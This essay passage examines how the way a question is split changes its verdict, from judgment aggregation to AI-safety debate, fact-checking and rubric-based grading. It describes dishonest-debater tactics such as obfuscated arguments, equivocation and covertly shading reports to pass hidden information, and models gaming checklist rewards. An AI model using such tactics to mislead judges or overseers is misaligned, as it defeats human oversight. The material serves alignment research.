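Suppose they vote on taxes in January and on one kind of spending in each of the next three months. They unanimously reject the tax rise, approve more money for education and health care, and then have to refuse more for defence even though two of the three want it. If they hold the same opinions but vote on taxes last, they approve all three spending increases and then have to accept a tax rise that nobody wants.

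List notes that the order can represent not only time but also which claims the group treats as more fundamental, so letting the premises decide is one way of choosing an order. For group choices, Aki Lehtinen adds that in some voting settings the order can matter even when majority preferences don't form an inconsistent cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### One person, copied

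If every judge is a copy of Hugh and sees the same material, the contract case can't arise, because nobody disagrees. This gives up the theorem's condition that everyone counts equally, since Hugh's opinions decide everything. But Hugh can be uncertain, and uncertainty produces the same pattern within one person's judgments.

Suppose a city will award two building contracts to two of three equally good firms. Hugh gives each firm a two-thirds chance of winning one. A copy of Hugh, asked whether the first firm will win a contract, answers yes because that is more likely than not. Two other copies answer yes for the other firms. A fourth copy, which has only these replies, concludes that all three firms will win contracts, which is impossible, even though no copy misjudged its own question. Multiplying the three two-thirds chances also gives a wrong answer, about 30 percent, when the true chance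 is zero.

Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, show why this case resembles the contract case. The three possible outcomes, each with one firm missing out, correspond to the three judges, and the probability of a claim corresponds to its share of the vote. They prove that, except in very simple cases, no rule for turning probabilities into yes-or-no verdicts can meet all four of these conditions: it works for any coherent set of probabilities, it gives complete and consistent verdicts, it bases the verdict on each claim only on that claim's probability, and, when every probability is already 0 or 1, it gives a yes to each claim at 1 and a no to each claim at 0.

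If Hugh may leave some questions open but must still accept everything that follows from his verdicts, he can say yes only when he is certain. A high threshold short of certainty doesn't work. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, Hugh can be 99.9999 percent sure that any given ticket will lose. But if he said yes to that for every ticket, he would have to accept that they all lose, which he knows is false.

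Dietrich and List think the least bad solutions are to let the verdict on one claim depend on the probabilities of others, or to stop requiring people to accept everything that follows from their verdicts. Both are awkward for amplification. The first conflicts with the purpose of splitting a question, which is to let someone judge one part without seeing the rest. The second is a problem because a tree of subquestions is of little use if the copy at the top can't draw conclusions from the replies.

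Order can matter for a single person too. In another of List's examples, someone finds each of these claims plausible when considering it alone:

- Young people should be free to decide what to do after school.
- If they should be free to decide, compulsory national service is not justifiable.
- Compulsory national service reduces crime among young people.
- If it reduces crime, it is justifiable.

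Hugh can reason validly to either answer, depending on where he starts. If he starts with freedom, he concludes that national service is not justifiable and later has to give up the idea that reducing crime would justify it. If he starts with crime, he concludes that national service is justifiable and has to give up the claim about freedom.

List proves that the order can reverse the verdict on a claim exactly when some of the person's initial dispositions imply the claim and others imply its negation. If Hugh's dispositions were perfectly consistent, the order couldn't reverse his verdicts. The one-target view can therefore fairly treat this kind of disagreement as a flaw in Hugh. But he could repair the flaw by giving up any one of the four claims, and logic doesn't determine which one he should give up.

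In *Framing as Path Dependence*, Gold and List (2004) use the same model to explain the disease problem. Many people find it plausible both that saving nobody is not a risk worth taking and that condemning some people to certain death is unacceptable. The first principle favors the sure program and the second favors the gamble. A question about lives saved may bring the first principle to mind, and people who accept it then choose the sure program. On this account, a framing effect requires a hidden conflict between claims and two wordings that lead people to consider those claims in different orders. Gold and List say more research is needed on when wording has this effect, so the model is a possible explanation of the experiments that has not yet been tested.

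In amplification, the order in which questions are answered can affect the final answer in several ways. Hugh reads each reply before he thinks of the next subquestion, and if the tree saves answers for reuse, the first branch to reach a question settles it for the others. If every copy starts afresh instead, earlier answers don't constrain later copies, but one branch may rely on national service being justifiable while another relies on the opposite. The final answer could then rest on both claims unless some copy happens to see both branches.

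### Comparing several splits

Developers could look for such conflicts by splitting a question in several ways and comparing the results. For the four tram forecasts from a single consultant, judging each forecast separately would produce 41 percent, and judging them in pairs would produce 64 percent. The two figures would match if the forecasts were independent and the judges accurate, so the gap is a reason to look for a connection or an error. Developers could also have one person build the best possible argument for a claim and another build the best possible argument against it. If both arguments pass, the procedure is too lenient to settle the question.

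These checks take a lot of work. A tree with four subquestions at each node and five levels below the top has 1,024 questions at the bottom. If every question is split in three different ways, each with four parts, the number grows to 12⁵, or 248,832. A developer who tries three splits only at the top triples the work but does not learn whether the lower splits matter.

The developer also has to decide what to do when the splits disagree. A majority vote among them brings back the contract problem, with splits in place of judges. Three splits could each produce consistent verdicts on contract, breach and liability, but the majority verdicts could still contradict each other.

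Accepting an answer only when all the splits agree is safer. If three splits of a yes-or-no question are each right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, they all agree about 52 percent of the time and are right in more than 98 percent of those cases. The other 48 percent of questions get no answer. Agreement is weaker evidence if the splits share a source of error.

When the tram forecasts disagree, one of the calculations is wrong, and more work could reveal the error. The two-part and three-part lists for the job offers also give different answers, but the developer could check every score and sum, find no error, and still not know which list to use.

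## Whether an opponent can expose a misleading way of splitting a question

A developer may not notice that a list counts something twice, but an opponent who wants the other answer to win has a strong reason to look for such errors. This incentive is part of the hope behind having AI systems debate in front of a human judge. If opponents reliably exposed loaded splits, it would matter much less who split the question. Ought's honest and malicious experts had already competed in this way, and in the second half of 2019 a team at OpenAI tested debate on people more directly.

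### Physics questions and a dishonest expert

Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving took short, tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Two debaters who understood the physics stood in for powerful AI systems, and a non-expert judged the debate. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, while the other used any tactic that worked to defend a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, because a slight edge for honesty would not have been enough to trust the method.

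At first the debaters took turns writing free text. This didn't work reliably, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. A dishonest debater could pretend not to understand an awkward question, complain that it was badly defined, and change the subject by asking a new one.

The dishonest debater could also control how the judge approached the problem by speaking first, breaking it down in the wrong way, and filling in each part with only true statements. The honest debater then had no false statement to point to and spent the debate attacking that breakdown, which seemed to work less well than presenting their own case.

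The team therefore changed the rules so that both debaters answered at the same time, each with explicit supporting subclaims, and neither could set the outline for the other. Each could then object to the other's subclaims or to how they fitted together. One disputed claim became the topic of the next round, in which the debaters supported their positions with further subclaims, and so on. The judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute. Under these rules the judge has two ways of breaking down the problem from the start, whereas Ought's film-review judges had only one.

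### Five primes up to ten

Narrowing the dispute gave the dishonest debater a new trick, which the team illustrated with prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7). Suppose the dishonest debater claims there are five, and supports this with the subclaims that three primes lie "between 0 and 5" and two lie "between 5 and 10". If the honest debater challenges the first subclaim, the dishonest one lists 2, 3 and 5. If the honest debater challenges the second, the dishonest one lists 5 and 7. The debate follows only one subclaim, so the judge sees a true statement either way.

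The trick works because "between" can include or exclude the numbers at each end:

| Reading of "between" | Primes from 0 to 5 | Primes from 5 to 10 | What is wrong with the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends count | 2, 3, 5 | 5, 7 | Adding the two counts 5 twice |
| Only the upper end counts | 2, 3, 5 | 7 | The second subclaim is false |
| Only the lower end counts | 2, 3 | 5, 7 | The first subclaim is false |
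| Neither end counts | 2, 3 | 7 | Both subclaims are false |

The argument fails under every interpretation, but a different part is wrong in each case. An honest debater can win only if the opponent must choose an interpretation before learning which part the debater will attack.

Cross-examination forces the debater to choose one meaning. The system saves a copy of the debater each time they make a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant and quote the reply to the judge. The copy has no record of which branch the debate has followed since, so it can't adapt its answer. In the team's example, it replies that "between 5 and 10" means more than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater then challenges the second subclaim, which is false on that reading. If the reply had included both ends, the honest debater would have challenged the addition instead. If the copies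 answer inconsistently, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team proposed substitutes. In one, a teammate leaves the room and later answers from the debater's notes. In another, the debaters replay the debate from the point where an unexpected answer would have mattered.

With primes, the honest debater could have objected that "between" was ambiguous. The physics debates were harder. "The iceberg's displacement" could refer to the ice alone or include the air inside it, and it could mean the volume below the waterline or the volume of water that would weigh the same. Debaters had about 250 characters, too few to rule out every wrong reading in advance.

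Cross-examination therefore stops an argument from relying on two meanings of the same phrase, which is one way wording can change a verdict. It makes each debater keep to one meaning, but the two debaters can still choose different ones. Two honest people could mean different things by "the better job" and answer every question about it consistently.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The team also proved that cross-examination greatly enlarges the class of problems that debate can settle, but the proof assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and so can find any flaw. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that real debaters often couldn't find the flaws.

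They called the problem obfuscated arguments. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but neither debater can work out its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, and divides the possible values of its smaller factor into two ranges. Together, the statements "there is no factor in the lower range" and "there is no factor in the upper range" would prove the claim. Exactly one of them is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without making progress towards factoring the number. The dishonest debater then splits each range again. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 statements and only one is false, so challenging one at random has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding the flaw.

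Judges could perhaps learn to distrust this particular trick, since the honest side has a much simpler proof. But as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build a similar argument for every physics question they studied. Honest arguments can also be long, with many steps that must all be right for the conclusion to hold. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says probably contains a mistake and the other says probably doesn't.

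An opponent can know that a split is misleading and still be unable to show where. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we may be able to trust an argument only if random checks would find a flaw should it be wrong, either because the argument is small or because overturning it would take many flaws. The same problem affects amplification, because a person can split an easy question into parts that no copy can answer.

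Other changes to the rules concerned framing. In each round, debaters could now also dispute which answer was better given everything said so far. This let an honest debater attack a set of true statements that together gave a false impression. Judges now chose the better of two answers instead of deciding whether claims were true, because truth can depend on definitions. It is unclear, for example, whether "The King of France is bald" is false or meaningless when France has no king. Finally, a "question-definer", who didn't see the debate, told the debaters what the original question meant.

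The question-definer prevented arguments about interpretation, but only by making one person's interpretation part of the procedure. The team also avoided questions that turned out to have a second defensible answer. This made sense for testing whether the honest side wins, but it left out the questions on which two sensible ways of splitting are most likely to lead to different answers.

### Verdicts that survive small mistakes

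*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a later design meant to protect the honest side when nobody can find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks an estimate, says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. If an argument has ten steps and one hidden flaw, the estimator can give each step a 10 percent chance of being false. A prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can't do much better than guess which estimate is badly wrong.

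The same tactic works against some correct arguments, because an estimator can sink a long chain of true steps by doubting each one a little. An honest prover therefore needs a split in which a little doubt about each part makes only a little difference to the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this stability. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a chance ε of getting the wrong answer,

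chance of a wrong overall result ≤ ρ × ε.

Suppose a claim about a drug is true if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of those 66, or about a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which makes ρ about 4. If only 50 studies support the drug, one wrong study is enough to overturn it, and ρ is 50. If an argument is a chain of 20 steps that all have to hold, ρ is 20.

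The prover needs to find only one stable split, and the rewards favor it over unstable ones. But a prover whose only split is unstable will lose on average, even when the claim is true. Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline how a developer might use this kind of debate to argue that an AI research assistant is safe. Their argument requires that small changes in the input probabilities don't change the outcome. They were not yet sure how to support this assumption, so they left the evidence for it blank. They point out that instability need not be dangerous, because the procedure would return no answer instead of a false one. But the procedure would be useless to a developer if most of their important questions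 turned out to be unstable.

Framing is one source of these changes. Suppose a slightly loaded wording makes judges answer each bottom-level question wrongly 2 percent of the time. With a ρ of 4, the chance of a wrong result could reach 8 percent one level up and 32 percent two levels up. Three levels up, the bound exceeds 100 percent, so it no longer limits the error. These are worst cases, but the effects psychologists have measured are often much larger than 2 percent. When decision analysts estimated the future size of their own society, dividing the possibilities differently moved their median probability by 15 percentage points.

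Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination, so a debater could define a term differently in different subclaims, as in the prime-number argument. They hope later designs will combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination.

### An opponent who may attack the split itself

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) let the opponent enforce stability. After one debater splits a claim and answers the parts, the other can either show that the result depends too much on small mistakes, which wins the debate immediately, or pick one of the parts and continue with that.

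In the drug example, a defender who relies on 50 of 99 studies loses because the margin is too thin. A defender who relies on 66 has a wide enough margin. But if the claim about the majority is false, at least 17 of those 66 answers are false, so an opponent who picks one at random has about a one in four chance of finding a false one. Over three levels of splitting, the chance of reaching a mistake at the bottom is at least one in 64. About 190 repetitions would then catch a false claim 95 percent of the time, whereas checking every question at the bottom of the tree would take 970,299 judgments. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do much better if it uses human judges only to answer questions.

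The opponent no longer has to find the flaw, which removes much of the worry about obfuscated arguments, at least for claims that have a stable split. But the proof assumes that every split the rules accept leads to the correct answer when its parts are answered correctly, so any two accepted splits must then give the same answer. People might accept that as a reasonable way to set up the problem for the drug studies, but for the two job offers it rules out by assumption the disagreement between the two-part and three-part lists.

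### Trials with models and human judges

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two small language models to play prover and estimator on questions about long texts. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed little information, rather than learning to argue honestly. Guan and Hou argue that lack of scale isn't the only reason, but both models had only about a billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about what much stronger models would learn. The experiment also doesn't test the stability assumption. The researchers had larger models check each final claim several times and take a majority vote, which makes those checks less noisy but doesn't show whether a few wrong checks would change the overall verdict.

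The largest of these recent trials with people, reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), tested presentation. In the trial, 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story, in which one AI system accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had one side's arguments rewritten to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, for example by adding jargon, length or a logical fallacy. They did this equally often for the right side and the wrong side. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2). Only 30 percent of the judges who saw a rewritten debate could say which side the rewriting favored, and those who could were less likely to choose that side.

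These results show that a judge can remain biased after hearing both sides, but they don't show whether an opponent could have helped by responding to the rewritten argument. The researchers left the other side's text unchanged, so it contained no objection to the jargon and didn't identify the fallacy. They also kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, which probably made the effect larger than it would be across all rewritten debates.

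Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the true accusation came first and 41 percent when it came second. This fits the OpenAI team's concern about who speaks first, but Liu and colleagues used only four stories and never changed the order within a story. The true side went first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap may only reflect a difference in difficulty between the two pairs.

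Even when a debate always ends in the right verdict, a debater can often choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In their mathematical model, one debater reports a long series of probabilities, and the other can successfully challenge only a report that is off by more than a set amount. The first debater can shade every report by less than that, still win, and convey a growing amount of information about some unrelated matter. The opponent can limit this by looking for small deviations that persist over many rounds, but doing so makes more work for the judge. In a debate held in ordinary language, someone could defend a tram line truthfully by talking only about clean air, and leave the judge more inclined to favor clean air in the next decision.

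### When both lists are fair

Opponents are well placed to expose omissions. If the case against the tram line leaves out the new businesses it would attract, the other side can add them. OpenAI's debaters could add missing points in their own words, unlike the experts who wrote Ought's rebuttals. The opponent still has to know what is missing, and the judge has to see why it matters.

In the job-offer example, by contrast, suppose the debater for job A lists nine considerations, six of which favor A, because salary, bonus and pension are listed separately while working hours get a single line. The debater for job B also lists nine, six of which favor B, because pay gets one line while evenings, weekends and holidays are listed separately. Every statement on both lists is true, each debater uses words consistently, and neither list omits anything the other includes. Both lists would also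 pass a stability test, since two of the six favorable answers would have to be wrong to overturn either majority.

Each debater can fairly object that the other's list gives too much weight to one side of life. The next round would be about how much pay should count, and splitting that question further only produces more questions about what matters. There is no factual mistake for the judge to find, but the judge still has to name a winner, and may name a different one if the question is worded differently. Buhl and colleagues avoid this difficulty by restricting their safety case to questions that don't involve value judgments.

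One reader of the 2019 results noticed that people can settle the question "Are viruses alive?" by explaining the complications, without answering yes or no. But someone who asks whether to do A or B still has to do one of them, even after hearing that "right" is too vague to decide between them.

Competition at least shows the judge both lists, when the judge might otherwise not know there was a second. If judges choose the better answer instead of the true one, a debater could also defend a third answer: take job A if pay is more than about 43 percent of what matters to you, and otherwise take job B. An opponent would struggle to find anything false in that answer, but it would win only if judges preferred it to a confident recommendation, which none of these experiments tested.

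## Whether the dependence remains when language models do the splitting

To test whether two splits of a claim lead to the same verdict, Ought would have needed a second tree and more judges for every claim. With language models, a researcher can keep the text, the evidence and the checker the same, change only the split, and repeat the comparison thousands of times. The results also bear on the one-target view's prediction that those who are better at splitting questions will increasingly reach the same answers.

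### Counting the true claims in a biography

Much of this work comes from automated fact-checking. *FActScore* (2023) introduced a way to measure how much of a long text is true:

1. A language model writes a text, such as a short biography.
2. Another model splits it into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information.
3. A checker decides whether a source such as Wikipedia supports each statement.
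4. The text's score is the number of supported statements divided by the total number.

The last step is a plain average. *OpenFActScore* (2025) states that this assumes every atomic fact matters equally. Whoever makes the list of facts therefore sets the weights, as with the two job offers.

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was a mathematician and a philosopher, but he was English and not a food critic. If a model splits the sentence into "Babbage was a French mathematician" and "Babbage was a philosopher and food critic", both parts are false and the sentence scores 0 percent. If the model states each of the four claims separately, two are true and the sentence scores 50 percent.

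Wanner and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by scoring biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models, changing only the splitting method. The table gives the percentage scores for four of the methods and four of the models.

| Splitting method | Statements per biography | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | InstructGPT | Alpaca 65B | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
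| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 43.6 | 46.9 | 35.3 |
| A prompt from another project, WiCE | 20.2 | 54.8 | 51.4 | 43.2 | 42.8 | 33.0 |
| A prompt inspired by Bertrand Russell's logic | 43.5 | 51.1 | 48.2 | 40.1 | 44.0 | 33.0 |
| A grammar parser | 33.2 | 35.6 | 36.8 | 31.5 | 36.5 | 24.1 |

Two pairs of models change order depending on the splitting method. GPT-4 ranks above ChatGPT except under the parser, and Alpaca ranks above InstructGPT except under the WiCE prompt.

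These reversals are only weak evidence against the one-target view, because the parser split sentences badly. It produced the statement "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights, and about 14 percent of its statements did not follow from the sentence they came from. Every method that prompted a language model gave an average between 33.0 and 35.3, although some produced more than twice as many statements as others. When the researchers dropped statements that the biographies had not made, Alpaca scored higher than InstructGPT under every method. The WiCE prompt had produced very few such statements, so it isn't clear why dropping them made a difference there. The parser method still ranked ChatGPT above GPT-4.

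The wording of the instruction also mattered little. Two prompts with different instructions but the same worked examples scored almost the same, 34.9 and 35.3. The examples, which showed the model how finely to split, seemed to have more influence.

### Splits that help weak checkers and hurt strong ones

A fact-checker often has to give one verdict on a whole answer. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compared three splitting prompts on this task, using data people had already labelled. One dataset contained 184 ChatGPT answers to general-knowledge questions. The researchers combined the parts' scores with a harmonic mean, a kind of average that one low score pulls down sharply. They measured success with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms.

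When GPT-4o-mini did the checking, it scored 71.6 on unsplit answers. Splitting the answers first lowered its score to 69.4, 64.5 or 54.3, depending on the prompt used to split them. With MiniCheck, a smaller specialised checker, all three prompts raised F1 from 48 to about 68. However, MiniCheck's average accuracy across supported and unsupported answers barely changed, so most of the F1 gain probably came from it giving one verdict more readily.

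Hu and colleagues explain the pattern with a trade-off. Write *A*(whole) and *A*(part) for the checker's accuracy on the whole text and on a typical part, *e* for the chance that a search for evidence misleads it, and *E* for the larger chance of trouble once there are several searches and a split that may itself be faulty. Then

accuracy without splitting = *A*(whole) × (1 − *e*)

accuracy with splitting = *A*(part) × (1 − *E*).

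Suppose *e* is 5 percent and *E* is 15 percent. If a weak checker judges 60 percent of whole texts and 75 percent of parts correctly, splitting raises its accuracy from 57 to 64 percent. If a strong checker judges 90 percent of whole texts and 95 percent of parts correctly, splitting lowers its accuracy from 86 to 81 percent. *MiniCheck*, the 2024 paper that introduced the specialised checker, had already found almost no change when GPT-4 checked claims in parts.

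Some of the faults are easy to see. One answer about the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, ended with the claim that the aircraft's success would depend on several factors, including its performance in combat. FActScore's prompt turned this into the statement "One factor is its performance in combat situations". A checker who sees only that statement can't tell what the factor affects. VeriScore's prompt left out the original sentence.

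The best evidence for convergence in this literature comes from what happened next. The researchers had a model look for such faults in each split and then revise it. The F1 scores, with GPT-4o-mini as the checker, were:

| Texts | FActScore's split | VeriScore's split | Gap | FActScore's, revised | VeriScore's, revised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT answers | 54.3 | 69.4 | 15.1 | 70.6 | 73.0 | 2.4 |
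| Bing Chat answers | 24.9 | 53.8 | 28.9 | 67.7 | 66.5 | 1.2 |
| Political claims | 40.4 | 48.0 | 7.7 | 46.4 | 48.3 | 1.9 |

Two methods that had disagreed badly became about equally accurate after a model corrected the mistakes in both. This is what we would expect if their disagreement came from error, though equal accuracy doesn't guarantee the same verdict on each text. That explanation is also more likely to hold for this task, because a sentence about the Su-57 already has a meaning that a split either preserves or loses.

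Researchers have not settled on one best way for language models to split claims. Wanner and colleagues preferred methods that produce many small statements supported by the original text. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that checkers do not perform best at the level of detail a given method produces, and describes a model trained to adjust the split to the checker. According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting helps only when each part comes with evidence specific to it, and giving every part the evidence for the whole claim can make the results worse.

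Subquestions can also bring in assumptions. If a claim says that a mayor delayed a tram line, "Why did the mayor delay it?" presupposes that the mayor did, which is what the checker is supposed to find out. In *If We May De-Presuppose*, Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025) removed such presuppositions and improved results by up to 2 to 5 percent. They note that prompt wording alone can change performance by up to 3 to 6 percent, and they found that the best models they tested were still sensitive to it.

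### When the list of criteria becomes the reward

Grading by rubric is closer to amplification, because it splits a judgment of helpfulness. A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached, and a model acting as judge decides which criteria an answer meets. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a well-known example, contains 5,000 health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. The physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could have earned.

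Developers now also train on such scores. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of thousands of medical and scientific questions, then rewarded another model for meeting them. If criterion *j* has weight *w*ⱼ, and *c*ⱼ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

*r* = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ.

The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

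One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has seven criteria with a total weight of 5.3, and recommending the right dose has a weight of only 1.0. The other six cover the formula, the calculation steps, the patient's data and so on. A thorough answer that recommends the wrong dose could earn 81 percent of the reward, while a brief answer with the right dose and the reason for caution would earn about 49 percent. A doctor might well prefer the brief answer. Treating the calculation as a single criterion would narrow the gap.

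The alternative is to show the judge the whole list and ask for a single score from 1 to 10. This avoids having to choose numerical weights, but it also hides how much weight the judge gave each item. It did best overall in the experiments, and Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as sometimes "brittle".

Some changes to the rubric did not hurt training. When the researchers removed the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional, the trained model scored 38.8 percent on a HealthBench sample, compared with 37.2 percent with the labels. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9 percent. On these questions, then, which criteria the rubric included mattered more than how much each one counted. These scores measure only average performance, though.

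*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares two ways of writing a checklist. In one, a model turns the user's instruction into yes-or-no questions. In the other, it first reads several answers of varying quality and lists the ways they could fail. A judge then scores two answers on each item, and training favors the answer with the higher weighted average. The researchers trained the same starting model with each method. On a test of instructions with several constraints, the starting model satisfied every constraint 71.4 percent of the time. Training raised this to 72.8 percent with checklists written from the instruction alone and 75.3 percent with checklists written after reading answers. On another test, the two trained models scored about the same.

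Early in that project, models learned to satisfy the checklists by writing an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added an item with the maximum weight to every checklist, to check whether the response addressed the request directly and in a suitable tone. This fix was sensible, but it was also a new decision about what counts as helpful.

### Splitting one criterion and reversing a ranking

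In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) ran an experiment similar to the one that Ought never ran. In a newer, professional version of HealthBench, they looked for criteria that each combined several items, split each criterion into equally weighted parts, and had the same judge regrade the same answers.

Splitting a bundle that requires "at least one of the following" should lower scores, because a single item earns full credit before the split. Splitting a bundle that requires "all of the following" should raise scores, because partial success earns nothing before the split. As expected, in the affected conversations, splitting the first type lowered scores by 8.4 points out of 100 with a light judge, and splitting the second type raised them by 18.9. The overall effect was reversed on a mental-health benchmark, because more than half of its "at least one" bundles were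 penalties.

This could change which of two answers wins. Suppose a patient complains of tiredness, and the rubric gives 6 points for discussing at least one of sleep, diet and exercise, and 3 points for suggesting a blood test. One answer discusses only sleep, and the other suggests only the blood test.

| Rubric | Answer about sleep | Answer about the blood test | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bundle worth 6; blood test worth 3 | 6 | 3 | Sleep |
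| Sleep, diet and exercise worth 2 each; blood test worth 3 | 2 | 3 | Blood test |

The judge found the same things in both answers each time. The case is plausible, since the answer satisfied exactly one item in 52 of the 219 bundles that the researchers could examine this way. They don't say that the physicians' version was wrong. A physician may have meant "at least one", and a physician would have to decide whether that was the intent.

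However, splitting all the bundles did not change the ranking of six AI models, although it lowered every model's overall score by up to about 3 points. This is reassuring for finding out which model is best on average. It is less reassuring for training, which compares different answers to the same question and so does not average out the effect of one badly split criterion.

### The same judge with a different list

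The effect can be much larger when a different author writes the whole list. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) built 12 imaginary cloud-computing systems with known security weaknesses and collected correct and flawed reports about them. A report passed only if judges answered "yes" to every check on a list.

The judge passed 96 percent of the correct reports when it used six checks that a researcher had written, but only 4 percent when it used twelve checks that Claude Opus 5.5 had written for the same systems. It caught every flawed report with both lists. Many of the model's checks required things that the task didn't, such as a recommendation to turn off anonymous access, though they weren't badly worded. Using a larger or smaller model as the judge, or presenting the checks as a paragraph or a set of scales, changed these figures by only a few points.

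A developer could easily overlook a fault like this because test sets for judges often consist mostly of answers with deliberately planted mistakes. If 90 percent of the reports in a set were flawed, another of the model-written lists would have been right 89 percent of the time, even though it rejected about 94 percent of correct reports.

The rule for combining the answers mattered just as much. Keeping all the judge's answers to that list but allowing one "no" raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6 to 69.4 percent.

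They also tested whether models' answers stuck to their sources, using responses that people had labelled as faithful or not. When a response had to pass all ten general checks, 41 percent of the faithful responses were accepted. When the judge read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave an overall verdict, it accepted 75 percent. A human reader might similarly forgive a small inference in a good answer, but a strict checklist would reject the answer for it.

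Other experiments changed a rubric's wording or order but kept its meaning. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), reordering or paraphrasing a rubric tended to shift scores less when the researchers had first converted it into a fixed specification than when the judge worked directly from the raw text. Scores also shifted less with short, simple rubrics. The best wording may also depend on whether the grading is split. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that detailed guidelines brought models closer to human markers when the models gave one overall grade, while brief keywords usually worked better when the models graded each trait separately.

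A verdict might survive rewording only because the judge is not paying attention to the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a check for this in which researchers reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria and kept the conversations and answers the same. A judge that read carefully should have reversed every verdict, but the judge did so in only 17 percent of cases for one set of answers and 32 percent for another. A small model wrote the reversed criteria and may have gotten some of them wrong, but that is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

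### Whether stronger models depend less on the split

Stronger models seem to agree more about how to apply a given list. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped small judge models most and brought them closer to large ones. In the security experiment, three sizes of Claude gave nearly the same results on each checklist. They disagreed widely only when given a vague rubric, which had them rate reports from 1 to 5 on general qualities and counted only a 5 as a pass. With that rubric, the smallest model passed 12.5 percent of correct reports and the largest passed 79.2 percent.

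There is much less evidence that language models agree about what should be on the list. Dixit and Hosseini had five models apply the same criteria to the same answers, and agreement was high, between 0.74 and 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers asked models which of those criteria were faulty, for example because they bundled several requirements together, agreement was only 0.08 to 0.30. One model labeled 11 percent of the criteria as bundles, and another labeled 30 percent.

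A stronger judge doesn't necessarily reduce the effect of a split either. Splitting "at least one" bundles lowered scores by 8.4 points with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as judge, but by 15.9 points when GPT-5.4 graded the same answers, possibly because a stricter judge gives credit for fewer items and the answer loses more when each item counts separately. Two judges are too few to establish a trend, but much of the effect is arithmetic and would remain even with a perfect judge.

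The evidence conflicts most sharply on the effects of revision. In fact-checking, having a model review its own splits narrowed the difference between two methods. But when Asgari and colleagues had models review rubrics for gaps and ambiguities, the rubrics got worse. Starting from the researcher's checks, the reviewing model added requirements until the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97 to 6 percent. Another rubric included a check, learned from human verdicts, that a report mention every real weakness. After the model deleted this check as "vague", the rubric caught between 8 and 25 percent of the omissions that nobody had planned for, down from 100 percent. Both the largest Claude model and the smaller ones did this.

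The likely explanation is that a model splitting a sentence can compare the parts with the original, whereas a model listing what makes a report good has only the task description and its own standard for a good report. If the description leaves something open, the model's own standard fills the gap. Most of the questions amplification is meant for need this second kind of split. As the AI system takes over the splitting from the human, the standard could drift without anyone deciding to change it.

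### What agreement among models can show

Several models could produce similar lists and similar verdicts for reasons unrelated to being right, so their agreement would be encouraging on the one-target view but not conclusive.

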